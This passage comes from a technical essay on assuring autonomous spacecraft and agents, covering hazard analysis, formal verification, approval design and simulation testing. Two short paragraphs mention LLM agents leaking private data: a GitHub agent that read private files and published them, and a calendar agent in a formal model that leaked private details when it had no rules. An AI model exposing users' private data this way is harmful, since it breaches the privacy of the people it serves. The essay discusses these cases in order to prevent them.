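An independent safeguard needs its own source of information about hazards as well as separate code. EO-1's fault protection came close to this, since other engineers had written it before the agent existed. For ground tests, the team wrote a safety monitor without using either of the agent's models. It read the actual commands and tracked each safety limit separately. But it took those limits from the same reviews as the models, so it would miss any hazard the reviewers had overlooked. One of the test simulators was less independent because it judged the agent's activities against the planner's own model, so it could not have exposed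 an error in that model.

Independence takes more work, because engineers must build and review every extra model. Chien and colleagues concede that a single model for the planner and the executive would be easier to validate. They kept two because the planner needed a description of how states and resources change over time, while the executive needed step-by-step procedures. A sensible approach would be to generate the routine checks but write the few that prevent the loss of the spacecraft by hand, from the original engineering documents.

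### Searching for hazards systematically

The EO-1 review depended on specialists thinking of what might go wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives them a procedure for the search, and it treats accidents as failures of control rather than only as broken parts. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a failed mission, and the hazards that could cause them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but wind blowing towards a city is not, because the plant's designers cannot control the wind.
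2. They draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They work out why each dangerous case might occur. The controller may have received false information, for example, or something may have prevented a correct command from taking effect.

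In the third step, analysts examining EO-1's command to turn would find the sun hazard both when the agent gives the command with a cover open and when it gives the command too early, before the cover has finished closing. They would also have to ask when failing to turn is dangerous, which they might easily forget if they thought only about commands the agent should not send.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The sensors reported a touchdown, so the computer treated the craft as landed and switched off the thrusters in mid-air. A search for broken parts could easily miss this problem, since the legs unfolded and the computer responded to touchdown as designed. In STPA's fourth step, analysts look for this kind of mismatch between the actual situation and the computer's model of it. STPA now has a cross-industry standard,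 SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025).

STPA is harder to apply to a neural network, which has no separate command for avoiding an obstacle. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) studied a learned controller for a delivery drone in a simulated forest. They divided the mission into stages and listed four dangerous actions for obstacle avoidance: failing to avoid an obstacle, swerving when there was none, reacting too late and reacting too weakly. They then looked for the conditions that led to these actions. The drone passed a tree successfully in every flight in still air, in 95 percent of flights in wind of 4.5 metres per second, and in 55 percent at 9 metres per second. Weak or excessive reactions caused most of the failures in the stronger wind.

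Senczyszyn and colleagues proposed a wind limit of 4.5 metres per second for flights among obstacles like those in training. Such a limit is useful because a drone can measure the wind and stay on the ground, but the evidence for the number is thin. They report 20 flights for the conditions they describe in detail, so a 95 percent success rate means one failure. One failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of anything from well under 1 percent to about 25 percent. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres its requirements allowed. A cautious operator would treat the limit as provisional until many more flights had confirmed it. The researchers also warn that their method cannot guarantee finding every hazard and that a real drone may fail in ways the simulation does not reproduce.

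### Which commands to hand over

Once engineers know which commands are dangerous and when, they can decide which to withhold from the agent, which to allow only with approval and which to let it issue unattended. The EO-1 team left orbit maintenance and management of the satellite's momentum to ground staff. The agent could run observations and the activities around them unattended, but only during periods for which staff had cleared it to command the satellite. Approving periods in advance suited the mission because an agent that needed approval for each picture would often have waited hours for the next contact, and the eruption it was meant to photograph might have ended.

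Engineers should consider how much time a person would have to review a command, as well as the harm it could do. A command is also better suited to unattended use if simple software can check it, as the executive could check the number of files. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* describes another kind of delegation, in which the operator chooses which trained controller flies the satellite and can override it with scripted commands.

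The same choices arise for agents built on language models. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In their example, the user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason to a colleague by email. The analysts list the people affected and what each values, then turn each value into a possible loss, such as a loss of privacy. From these losses they derive rules for the agent's actions, which software enforces. The software always blocks some actions, such as emailing private details to outsiders, and requires others, such as telling everyone invited that a meeting has moved. It allows safe actions without asking and asks the user about uncertain ones.

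Doshi and colleagues keep the last group small because people who receive too many requests for confirmation get used to approving them. They also want a separate program to enforce the rules by intercepting each action before it takes effect, much as EO-1's executive and flight software did, so that safety does not depend on the language model following instructions. They had not yet built this program, but they had tested the rules on a small formal model of the agent, using software that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software soon found ways for the agent to leak private data when there were no rules. Once the rules were added it found none, and the agent could still move meetings. However, the guarantee depends on correct labels, because the rules will let a private appointment through if the calendar labels it as public.

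Limits on single commands can also miss dangerous combinations. Doshi and colleagues cite a case in which an agent on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, read private files and then published them. An agent might need permission for both actions, and only the sequence is harmful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies this as a general weakness and adds that the rules themselves may be wrong. On a satellite, a hundred permitted pictures could drain the battery even if no single picture would, so EO-1's executive checked the charge before every command instead of relying on a list of permitted commands.

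### The same analysis for evacuation alerts

A hypothetical agent that watches river levels and drafts evacuation alerts for a county would need limits that prevent errors like Hawaii's false missile warning of January 2018. An officer chose the real alert instead of the test version, then confirmed the choice when prompted. PreventionWeb's *All-hazards preparedness improvement action plan and report* describes how a single activation automatically sent the warning to mobile phones, radio and television. The prompt did not help because it went to the person who had already made the mistake. The officer's agency later required a second person to confirm every real alert, according to Shepherd's *How a poor user interface design caused the Hawaii missile scare*.

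The table below applies EO-1's layers to this agent. It is an illustration, and the safeguards and times are invented.

| Layer | An alert tells the wrong people to leave, or nobody has ordered an evacuation | A necessary alert goes out late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Staff procedures | A second person phones the incident commander and compares the area before release | If nobody approves or rejects a draft within 3 minutes, the duty manager's phone rings |
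| Drafting agent | It copies the area from the signed order and leaves a blank if there is none | It starts a draft as soon as a river passes its flood level |
| Separate checking program | It rejects a draft whose area differs from the order in the county's records | It reads the river gauges itself and sounds an alarm if no draft appears within 2 minutes |
| Alert gateway | It accepts a release only from two staff accounts, never from the agent's | Staff can send a prewritten alert while the agent is down |

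Every extra approval makes a false alert less likely but a late one more likely. EO-1's engineers could settle such conflicts by giving up a picture, but the county has to send its alerts, so its analysts need to set a time limit on each approval and specify what happens when it runs out.

The checks can also share mistakes, as EO-1's did. If the agent and the checking program used the same outdated map, the program would not detect that the agent's area left out a new housing estate. The second person's phone call protects against this only if that person asks the commander to name the streets, instead of reading out the draft and asking whether it is correct.

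The analysts should also consider the command that cancels an alert. In Hawaii, the correction took more than half an hour, and Shepherd reports that sending it required a higher level of permission and federal approval. The county could have the agent draft a cancellation with every alert, and let the two people who released the alert send the cancellation without further approval.

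## Proving properties of the agent's decisions

Hazard analysis gives engineers limits that the agent must never break, but tests cannot cover every situation in which it might break them. Formal verification uses logic to cover every situation that a precise description of the system allows. Its most common form in robotics is model checking, in which a computer searches all the reachable states of a model for violations of a stated property. In *Verification for space robotics*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues count 32 uses of model checking in robotics research from 2007 to 2018 and three of theorem proving, which derives a property step by step from a logical description of the system.

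### How model checking works

Suppose two programs on a satellite take turns. The pointing program points the satellite at the next target, adds one to a counter, sends the camera program a signal and pauses until it gets a signal back. The camera program checks the counter. If the counter has gone up, it takes a picture and signals back. If not, it pauses until a signal arrives. A signal restarts a program that has paused, but has no effect on one that is still running.

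The satellite's processor can switch between the programs at any moment, so their steps can mix in different orders. One order stops both for good:

1. The camera program checks the counter and finds no new target, so its next step is to pause.
2. Before it can pause, the processor switches to the pointing program, which turns the satellite, raises the counter, sends its signal and pauses. The signal has no effect, because the camera program is still running.
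3. The processor switches back, and the camera program pauses.

Each program now waits for a signal that only the other can send, a situation called deadlock. A test would probably miss it. Suppose the gap between the check and the pause lasts a tenth of a millisecond, and the signal is equally likely to arrive at any moment in a one-minute cycle. The chance that it arrives during the gap is one in 600,000 per cycle, so a 300-hour test, with 18,000 cycles, would have about a 3 percent chance of revealing the fault.

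A model checker covers every order in which the two programs can take their steps. It starts from the initial state and lists every step that either program could take next. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more, and here it finds seven states.

| State | Camera program | Pointing program | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About to check the counter | About to signal | 2 or 3 |
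| 2 | Found no new target, about to pause | About to signal | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | About to check the counter, which has gone up | Paused | 6 |
| 4 | Paused | About to signal | 6 |
| 5 | About to pause, although the counter has gone up | Paused | 7 |
| 6 | Taking the picture | Paused | 1 |
| 7 | Paused | Paused | None |

State 7 has no next state, and the checker prints the path to it, which is 1, 2, 5, 7. Engineers can repair the fault by putting the check and the pause in a critical section, a single step that the processor cannot interrupt. States 2, 5 and 7 then disappear, and each of the other four has a next state, which proves that the programs cannot deadlock in this model.

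Engineers can also check properties of their own, which they usually write in temporal logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment from now on". The rule that a satellite may turn only with its covers closed becomes

□(turning → covers_closed),

and the requirement that every requested picture eventually gets taken becomes

□(picture_requested → ◇picture_taken).

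### The Remote Agent's deadlock

Remote Agent, which flew on NASA's Deep Space One probe in 1999, had three parts. A planner turned goals into plans, an executive carried them out by running many tasks side by side, and a diagnostic program called Livingstone detected faults and suggested repairs. In April and May 1997, computer scientists at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes both this work and what happened in flight.

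The part they checked kept tasks from interfering with each other. One task might need a camera on while another tried to turn it off, so a task had to lock a condition such as "camera on" in a shared table before bringing it about. A background program compared the table with the actual state of the spacecraft. If the camera went off unexpectedly, this program had to stop the tasks that depended on it. The researchers checked that every task released its locks before it ended, and that

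□(property_broken → ◇tasks_informed),

meaning that whenever a locked condition failed, the tasks relying on it would eventually find out.

The researchers rewrote about 3,000 lines of the executive's code by hand as a 500-line model, leaving out details that did not affect the table and allowing only a few tasks. This took about 12 person-weeks. SPIN then searched between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less, and the work exposed five errors. Four were concurrency errors, which arise when parallel programs mix their steps in an unexpected order, and the fifth only made some code run twice. In one case, a task interrupted while releasing a lock would end without releasing it. In another, the background program checked for changes, found none and then paused, so it missed any change made between the check and the pause. The researchers suggested a critical section to fix this error,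 which the camera program also had. The executive's programmers said they would probably not have found the errors otherwise.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space One at 11:04 a.m. California time on 17 May 1999. By 7 a.m. the next day it had achieved 70 percent of its objectives, but it had not carried out an expected command, and engineers found that its executive had stopped. Two of the executive's parallel programs were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. One of them had missed its event, which arrived after the program checked a counter but before it paused to wait.

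The rest of the spacecraft was healthy, and the designers had provided a single command to switch the experiment off. The team found the cause that afternoon. They wrote a repair, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur. On Friday the agent completed the remaining 30 percent of its objectives in a six-hour run. Chien reports that the agent was in control for about 48 hours over two periods, but the times given by Havelund and colleagues imply that it worked normally for at most about 26 of those hours.

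Engineers had found between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months of testing, mostly on simple simulators, and had run the system for more than 300 hours on a testbed at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The deadlock had not appeared in thousands of runs because it depended on timing, which testers did not control and which changed with whatever else the computer was doing.

After the failure, the Ames group challenged itself to find the bug over a weekend without talking to the people who had already found it. One team read the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second team, which had not heard what the first suspected, wrote a small Java model of those lines. By Sunday morning, the group had used Java PathFinder, a tool it had built to translate Java programs for SPIN, to find the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

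The weekend's work is weaker evidence for model checking than the work of 1997, when nobody knew whether there was a fault to find. This time the group knew that a fault existed and that it involved an exchange of signals between the planner and the executive. Members of both teams also recognised the pattern from two years earlier, so people did most of the narrowing down and the checker confirmed what they suspected.

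The 1997 check missed the fatal error because it did not cover the faulty code, which programmers wrote after the check had ended. The checkers were evaluating a technique and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole agent. A proof about one part of a program gives no assurance about the rest, or about later versions. When a check finds a mistake, engineers should search the rest of the code for the same pattern and repeat the search whenever the code changes.

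Finding no errors in the model also does not prove that the real code has none. The researchers had simplified the code by judgement, without proving that the simpler version kept every error, so SPIN could have missed errors in what they left out. When SPIN did report an error, they could look for it in the real code, and they found it there every time.

Writing a precise description of a system can expose mistakes even before a computer searches it for errors. In *Experience Using Formal Methods for Specifying a Multi-Agent System*, Rouff, Rash and Hinchey described a NASA prototype in which ten agents ran a satellite's ground control. They found that the design often did not state what an agent should do if another never replied. They also found a timing error that could make the software page a second engineer if a fault report arrived while the first was logging in. However, the work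 took so long that the results arrived after the project had ended.

### Checking what an agent decides

The Remote Agent errors could have occurred in any software whose parts run in parallel. To verify an agent's choices, engineers also need to state properties of its reasons. This is easiest with a belief-desire-intention agent, a rule-based agent that keeps its beliefs, desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing) separate.

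In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) separate the decision-making agent from the controllers that run motors and thrusters. A program between them turns measurements into statements the agent can use. For example, it might report a fuel pressure as "a thruster is broken". The researchers list every statement that could reach the agent and have a model checker try all the combinations. They don't need to model how fuel leaks, because the checker covers every report the agent could receive about it.

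This changes what they can prove. "Nothing bad ever happens" is □¬bad, a claim about the world. Dennis and colleagues instead prove

□B ¬bad,

where B means "the agent believes". In other words, the agent never knowingly chooses something bad. It may still cause harm if its beliefs are false.

Their checker, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's program instead of a hand-written model of it. This approach, called *model checking of programs*, removes the risk of a translation error, which is important if an authority has to certify the software itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that the check takes place before use, so it does not slow the agent down, and that engineers could put the proved properties into plain language for people to compare with what they asked for. *Safe-ROS* (2025) discusses the same checker in its work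 on robots that inspect a UK nuclear site.

#### Searching for a survivor

In Dennis and colleagues' simplest scenario, a robot searches a collapsed building for one trapped person. The building is a grid of squares, and the robot can detect the person only when both are in the same square. It may leave once it has found the person or searched everywhere. The checker proved that

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty)).

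The proof shows that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. This holds for every pattern of sensor reports. However, the area may not really be empty, because a faulty sensor could make the robot miss someone.

The checker also proved that if the robot never believes it has seen the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To reach a conclusion about the actual person, the researchers added three assumptions: the robot detects the person exactly when they share a square, it is always in the square where it believes it is, and the person stays still.

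Suppose the robot never detected the person. It would eventually believe that it had visited every square, including the person's. Its beliefs about its position are correct, so it would have been in that square, and its sensor works, so it would have detected the person. This contradicts the assumption, so the robot must find the person.

A logic program confirmed the result for a three-by-three grid. The proof fails without the third assumption, because a person could crawl into a square that the robot had just left.

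Proofs about teams of robots need additional assumptions. Dennis and colleagues proved that a searching robot sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that a lifting robot that receives the message eventually believes it has freed the person. Combining these results requires assuming that messages always arrive. For a lifting robot that keeps working until its sensors detect no more rubble, they could prove only that it will form the intention to free the person, because the rubble might never clear.

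#### Holding a satellite formation

The satellite example used software that other work on agent control had already produced and tested. Satellites in low orbit had to take up positions in a formation. Each had thrusters along three axes, and each thruster had two fuel lines, so the agent could switch lines if one broke. For a satellite assigned to the middle of a line, with no thruster failures, the researchers proved that

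(planning succeeds ∧ execution succeeds) → ◇B maintaining(middle).

"Planning succeeds" means that whenever the agent asks for a route to its position, it eventually receives one. "Execution succeeds" means that whenever the agent follows the route, it eventually believes it has arrived. If both hold, the agent will eventually believe it is keeping its place in the middle.

The proof assumes the arrival rather than proves it. It shows that the agent will ask for a route, follow it and then settle into holding its position, whatever order the reports come in. An agent without this property could get stuck between those steps, as Remote Agent did.

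If we also assume that a satellite which believes it is in the middle really is there, the result applies to its actual position as well as to the agent's beliefs. Engineers can then estimate from test results how often the conclusion will hold. Suppose tests show that planning succeeds in 99 percent of cases, execution succeeds in 98 percent, and the position reading is correct in 99 percent. At least one of the three fails in at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 percent of cases, so the satellite reaches its place in at least 96 percent.

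Model checking also found faults in this software that simulation and tests on physical satellite models had missed. For example, the agent had no suitable plan if it received a report of another broken thruster after giving up a manoeuvre, or if a thruster it had repaired broke again. The researchers added plans for these cases.

Checking time rose quickly with the number of possible reports. The check without thruster failures covered 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of the three thrusters could fail, a similar check covered 16,609 states and took almost 79 minutes. Dennis and colleagues could prove that the agent would recover from a failure and reach its position only by allowing failures in just one thruster, because the search became too large with all three. They list the permitted inputs beside each result, since a reader who saw only the formula might think the proof covered any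 failure.

#### Joining proofs about decisions and physics

A program that is good at checking decisions may be poor at calculating motion. For a car that keeps its distance from the one in front, Dennis and colleagues therefore built on an earlier proof by Loos and colleagues, who had used equations of motion to show that cars would not collide if they followed certain rules. One of these rules allows a car to accelerate only when the gap is safe. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also had goals of its own, such as driving at the speed limit, and proved that

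□(A accelerate → B safe),

where A marks the agent's latest action. Whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that the gap is safe. Together, the two proofs rule out a collision in the mathematical model of the road, provided that the car measures the gap correctly and responds to its controls as the equations predict.

### Why space missions seldom rely on proofs

Chien's survey of autonomy software in flight shows that missions have rarely used these methods. It covers Remote Agent, the agent on the satellite EO-1, the small satellite IPEX, image-analysis programs on Mars rovers, and a planner in preparation for the Perseverance rover. In every case, most of the effort went into testing and reviews of the code and design by people. Formal methods usually meant static analysers, which scan code for common mistakes without running it. Besides Remote Agent, the main exception was the Curiosity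 rover, where engineers used SPIN to search critical parts of the flight software for concurrency errors.

Chien notes that reviews take a lot of expert time and that testing leaves errors behind. Even the space shuttle's carefully checked software had about 0.1 defects per thousand lines after release, and a broader survey of software found 1.4. At those rates, Perseverance's planner, with about 56,000 lines, would fly with between 6 and 78 defects. Yet four obstacles have kept missions from using formal methods more.

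To prove properties of an agent's decisions, engineers must formally describe the software, the rules by which it runs and the properties to check. Much of this work is useful only for the proof, and the descriptions may be wrong.

Spacecraft software deals with geometry, continuously changing quantities such as battery charge, and several ways of measuring time. Each is hard to express in a form that a checker can search, and space software often combines all three.

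The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which can make a full search intractable. A partial search may still find errors quickly, but it cannot prove that there are none, which is also the main weakness of testing.

Choosing which details to keep in the model takes expertise, because the model must be small enough to search but still contain the behaviour that matters. Chien notes that world-class specialists did this for Curiosity.

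Advocates of formal methods do not claim that they can cover a whole spacecraft, so the dispute is mostly about how far to apply them. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that an autonomous robot is correct. Cardoso and colleagues recommend choosing methods for each component separately. For a simple planetary rover, they would use only testing on the vision software, but would add simulation and formal proof for the planner and the agent that chooses between its plans. They applied this approach to a simulated Curiosity rover patrolling four points. A model checker proved, for instance, that whenever the agent sets off for point A, it eventually believes that it is patrolling there.

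Dividing the system in this way eases the problems of representation and tractability, because the checker no longer has to deal with geometry or battery chemistry. But it does little to solve the specification problem and can make the overall assurance hard to judge. Cardoso and colleagues propose a score that counts how many of three kinds of method engineers have used on each of four components. Their rover gets 9 out of 12, or 75 percent. The score is a useful summary of effort, but it doesn't measure the chance that the rover works, because a poor test of the vision software would count as much as a full proof about the planner.

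Despite his doubts, Chien is optimistic, and he considers formal methods essential for future space autonomy because testing and reviews will not keep up as agents become more complex. His own EO-1 agent gives some reason for caution about what proofs would add. Most of its problems in flight came from wrong models, which a proof that the agent obeyed its models would not have exposed.

### Language models as writers of specifications and proofs

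Knowing which properties to specify is one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025). NASA's tool FRET helps by letting engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, which it translates into logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes an extension that adds probabilities, so an engineer could require a camera cover to close in time with at least 99 percent probability. Someone still has to rewrite each ordinary-language requirement in the restricted form.

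Language models can do some of that rewriting. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, tested this on the 79 requirements for software that turns a satellite toward the sun when it has lost its orientation. Experts had translated 76 of them into temporal logic as a reference, and judged the other three too general to translate. GPT-4o, now an old model, got 27 of the 76 right when it was simply asked to translate the document. The researchers then gave it a dictionary that linked engineering terms to variables in the software, and a set of sentence templates that made the timing explicit. A fixed program converted the completed templates into logic. This method got 67 right, compared with 53 without the dictionary and 41 without the templates, so most of the improvement came from making the timing explicit.

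One requirement shows why small errors matter. If the satellite navigation signal is missing for more than 12.8 seconds in a certain mode, the computer must switch immediately to the star tracker, a camera that finds the satellite's orientation from the stars. The new method produced

□((mode = inertial ∧ signal_lost ∧ timer > 12.8) → star_tracker_on).

An earlier translation tool produced a formula of the form □((a ∧ b) → ◇c). It omits the 12.8-second limit, and ◇ requires only that the switch happen eventually, so a satellite that switched an hour late would pass. The formula is syntactically valid, and a model checker would accept it.

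*Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies this as the main weakness in the field. In one test of translating descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's answers were well formed but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current ones perform, but any model that makes such mistakes can lead to a proof of the wrong property, which gives false assurance.

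Writing proofs is safer to delegate, since a separate program checks every step and rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, whole lemmas, the intermediate statements used to build larger proofs. It wrote complete proofs for the proof checker Coq without human intervention. The paper attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing proofs by hand. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code produced checked proofs for more than thirty published algorithms in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

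These results remove much of the need for expert effort that Chien describes as an obstacle, at least for programs that engineers can describe exactly. Published algorithms are a favourable case, because their authors have already stated what the algorithms should do. A flight agent's requirements may be vague or incomplete. In the Dafny work, Claude Code also wrote the specifications, so the workflow included human review. For a spacecraft, reviewers could use the time saved on proofs to check specifications. For each formula, they could use the checker to generate an example that satisfies it, such as a satellite that switches an hour late, and see whether an engineer would accept that behaviour.

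### What lies outside the proof

A proof covers the model or program that the checker searched, under the stated assumptions. It usually does not cover sensors, motors or learned components. If the rescue robot used a neural network that failed to recognise one person in twenty, the proof that it visits every square would still hold, but the robot would leave those people behind.

Engineers can sometimes treat a learned component like a sensor and check the rest of the agent against any output the component might produce. Suppose a neural network proposes thruster commands for a satellite and a simple program blocks those above a limit. A model checker can prove that no command above the limit gets through, without examining the network. It cannot prove that the permitted commands will take the satellite where it needs to go.

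The same approach works for some agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes AgentProof, a tool that extracts a map of the possible steps from an agent's surrounding program and searches it for forbidden paths. Of 18 workflows, 55 percent broke a rule about where a human had to approve a step. The tool took less than a second for maps of up to 5,000 points. But it needs a map fixed in advance, and many language-model agents choose their steps as they go. According to the survey, existing verification systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while long programming tasks can take hundreds.

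Each assumption in a proof therefore needs its own evidence. Before relying on the rescue robot, engineers would have to measure how often it detects a person under dust and rubble, and how often it correctly identifies the square it is in. They can also generate monitors from the same formulas to detect when an assumption fails during use. A person who moves would break the third assumption, so the robot may need a plan to search the building again.

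## Testing in simulation and then in stages on the real system

A proof that an agent respects its model of a satellite is only as reliable as the model, and engineers learn how accurate the model is by running the agent. Simulator tests are cheaper, faster and less risky than tests on the real system, so most projects start with them and then give the agent control of the real system in stages. The agent on the satellite EO-1 is again the best-documented case.

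### How the EO-1 team chose its tests

Cichy and colleagues identified 36 settings that could affect the agent's behaviour, such as whether a camera cover was closed and when a ground station came into view. Allowing only two values for each, one normal and one faulty, they counted 2^36 combinations, or more than 68 billion. A test took a few hours on average, and at three hours each, one computer would need more than 23 million years to run them all.

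The team therefore based its tests on a routine sequence of operations. The satellite turns toward a target, takes a picture and turns back to face straight down. Its data recorder holds five pictures, so after at most five it sends the data to Earth and clears the recorder. Each test covered seven days of operations and departed from this routine in some way. For every setting, the team defined nominal values, off-nominal values that were unusual but acceptable, and extreme values that represented failures.

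| Setting | Nominal | Off-nominal | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a picture | 8 seconds, give or take 2 | Give or take 5 | 0 or 60 seconds |
| Length of a ground contact | 10 minutes, give or take 1 | Give or take 3 | Any |
| Periods in which the agent may command the satellite | Up to 3 | 3 to 5 | More than 5 |
| Orbits between those periods | 2 to 7 | 1 or 8 | 0, or more than 8 |

One set of tests ran the routine unchanged, so that engineers could easily trace any fault. Another drew each setting at random from a bell curve around its normal value, with 95 percent of values falling in the nominal or off-nominal range. A given setting is therefore extreme in about one test in 20, and three particular settings, if they vary independently, are all extreme in only about one test in 8,000. The team also made sets that favoured unusual values, because ordinary random testing would seldom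 reach such combinations.

The remaining tests changed the satellite's situation while the agent was working. The simulator could return a result the agent did not expect, or alter any reading at any moment, as if a part had failed. The agent has to respond to such changes, and it may respond incorrectly.

In the first six months, the automated tests covered more than six years of simulated operations, which amounts to little more than 300 week-long tests out of 68 billion combinations. The campaign's value therefore depended on how well the engineers had chosen the settings and the routine. A fault that appeared only under an unlikely combination, or under a condition missing from the list, could easily go undetected.

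A test passed only if the agent broke no limit. The team's independent safety monitor represented each limit as a set of states. For the Hyperion camera, such a monitor would move to the state "on" when it detected the switch-on command, start a clock, and report a violation if 19 minutes passed without a switch-off command. This check did not depend on the agent's reasons for using the camera. The team treated every violation as a high-priority defect. Its flight testbeds also used a simulator, built independently by other developers, that modelled parts of the satellite missing from the agent's own models.

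### What a failure-free year is worth

Before clearing a version of the software for flight, the team had to run it for a set time on each kind of testbed (a ground copy or simulation of the real system) without an identified failure. The team's fastest testbeds resembled the satellite least.

| Testbed | Match to the satellite | Failure-free time required | Highest failure rate compatible with that record |
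|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris computers | Low: could test the models but not the timing | 1 simulated year | 3.4 per 10,000 hours, or 3 a year |
| Ten single-board computers | Moderate: ran the satellite's operating system | 1 month | 42 per 10,000 hours, or 3 a month |
| Flight testbeds | Moderate to high: the best ran the satellite's flight software | 1 week | 179 per 10,000 hours, or 3 a week |

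The last column uses the same reasoning as the example of the vehicles that would have to drive for centuries. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

If the true rate were high enough to make this chance less than 5 percent, a failure-free run would be surprising, so engineers can rule out such rates with 95 percent confidence. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, and the upper limit is therefore

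λ ≈ 3/T.

A year has 8,760 hours, so a failure-free year supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/8,760, or about 3.4 failures in 10,000 hours. The agent may be far better, but the test does not establish it. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in ten years, the team would have needed 30 failure-free years.

The calculation also covers only the failures that the testbed can reproduce. The failure rate in orbit is

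λ_orbit = λ_reproducible + λ_hidden,

and a year in the simulator puts no limit at all on the second term. Cichy and colleagues warn that many behaviours of the code appeared only with the satellite's own operating system, compiler and processor. For a fault that depends on the satellite's exact timing, the relevant evidence is therefore the week on the flight testbeds, which leaves room for a failure every two or three days. The simulators did hide some errors that later came to light in flight.

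Remote Agent's 300 hours of ground testing without a deadlock did not rule out a rate as high as one deadlock per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock in the first 20 hours of flight would have been 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent.

The single-board computers and flight testbeds ran no faster than real time, so gathering more evidence on them was slow. Ten boards running side by side could have accumulated a year of failure-free operation in about five weeks, but the team would have had to repeat the test for every new version. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A version that fails three times a year on average has a 5 percent chance of running for a year without failing. If engineers submitted ten such versions without fixing the problem, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40 percent. The evidence therefore includes a log of all the failed attempts.

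### The gap between simulation and flight

EO-1's engineers used simulators to check models that people had written. A learned controller gets its behaviour from the simulator, so it also learns the simulator's mistakes. Engineers call the difference between behaviour in simulation and in reality the simulation-to-reality gap. The experiment on InnoCube, the small satellite built in Würzburg and Berlin, is useful because Djebko and colleagues published what the controller did in both simulation and reality.

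They trained the network, which they named LeLaR, entirely in simulation. The network earned its highest scores when the satellite was within about one degree of its target. If θ is the angle left to turn, the training program calculated the error as

1 − cos(θ/2),

which equals 0.000038 at one degree, the threshold for the top score. The network earned less while it was approaching the target and lost points for moving away from it. In the last phase of training, it also lost points for turning faster than 10 degrees a second and for changing its commands abruptly. That phase lasted a billion steps of one simulated second each, equivalent to about 32 years of practice.

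The team varied the orbit, the starting rotation and the sensor errors, as well as the satellite's resistance to turning, between simulated attempts. It had measured the sensor errors on a copy of the hardware in a cooled vacuum chamber, and made them 20 percent larger for training.

InnoCube was unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's field twisted it more than the designers had assumed. The team estimated the effect from flight data and updated the simulation. The safety limits also tightened after launch. Wheels that could reach 16,400 revolutions per minute now had to stay below 1,500 on two axes and 700 on the third, and the team trained the network further under these limits. Djebko and colleagues call the transfer "zero-shot" because the network had no practice on the real satellite, but the simulator had already been updated with data from orbit. Designers of a probe that must work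 on arrival at a distant planet might not have the same opportunity.

The team deliberately left other discrepancies out of the training. Each reaction wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes failed to respond, and its measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute even though its true speed had not changed. The simulation also assumed that two sets of magnetic coils would compensate for the satellite's magnetism, but only one was used, for safety reasons.

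On 17 December 2025 the network made seven turns in orbit, six of them nominally identical. The team ran the same turns in simulation and timed each one until the error on every axis had stayed below one degree for at least 15 seconds.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, seconds | 14 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 34 |
| Orbit, seconds | 44 | 92 | 66 | 44 | 96 | 74 | 44 | 66 |

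The network reached the target every time but took about twice as long as in simulation. Six more turns from varied starting positions gave a similar result, averaging 87 seconds in orbit and 45 to 50 in simulation (the published times for one simulated turn disagree). If the specification had allowed 60 seconds for a turn, the controller would have passed all seven tests in simulation but failed four of them in orbit.

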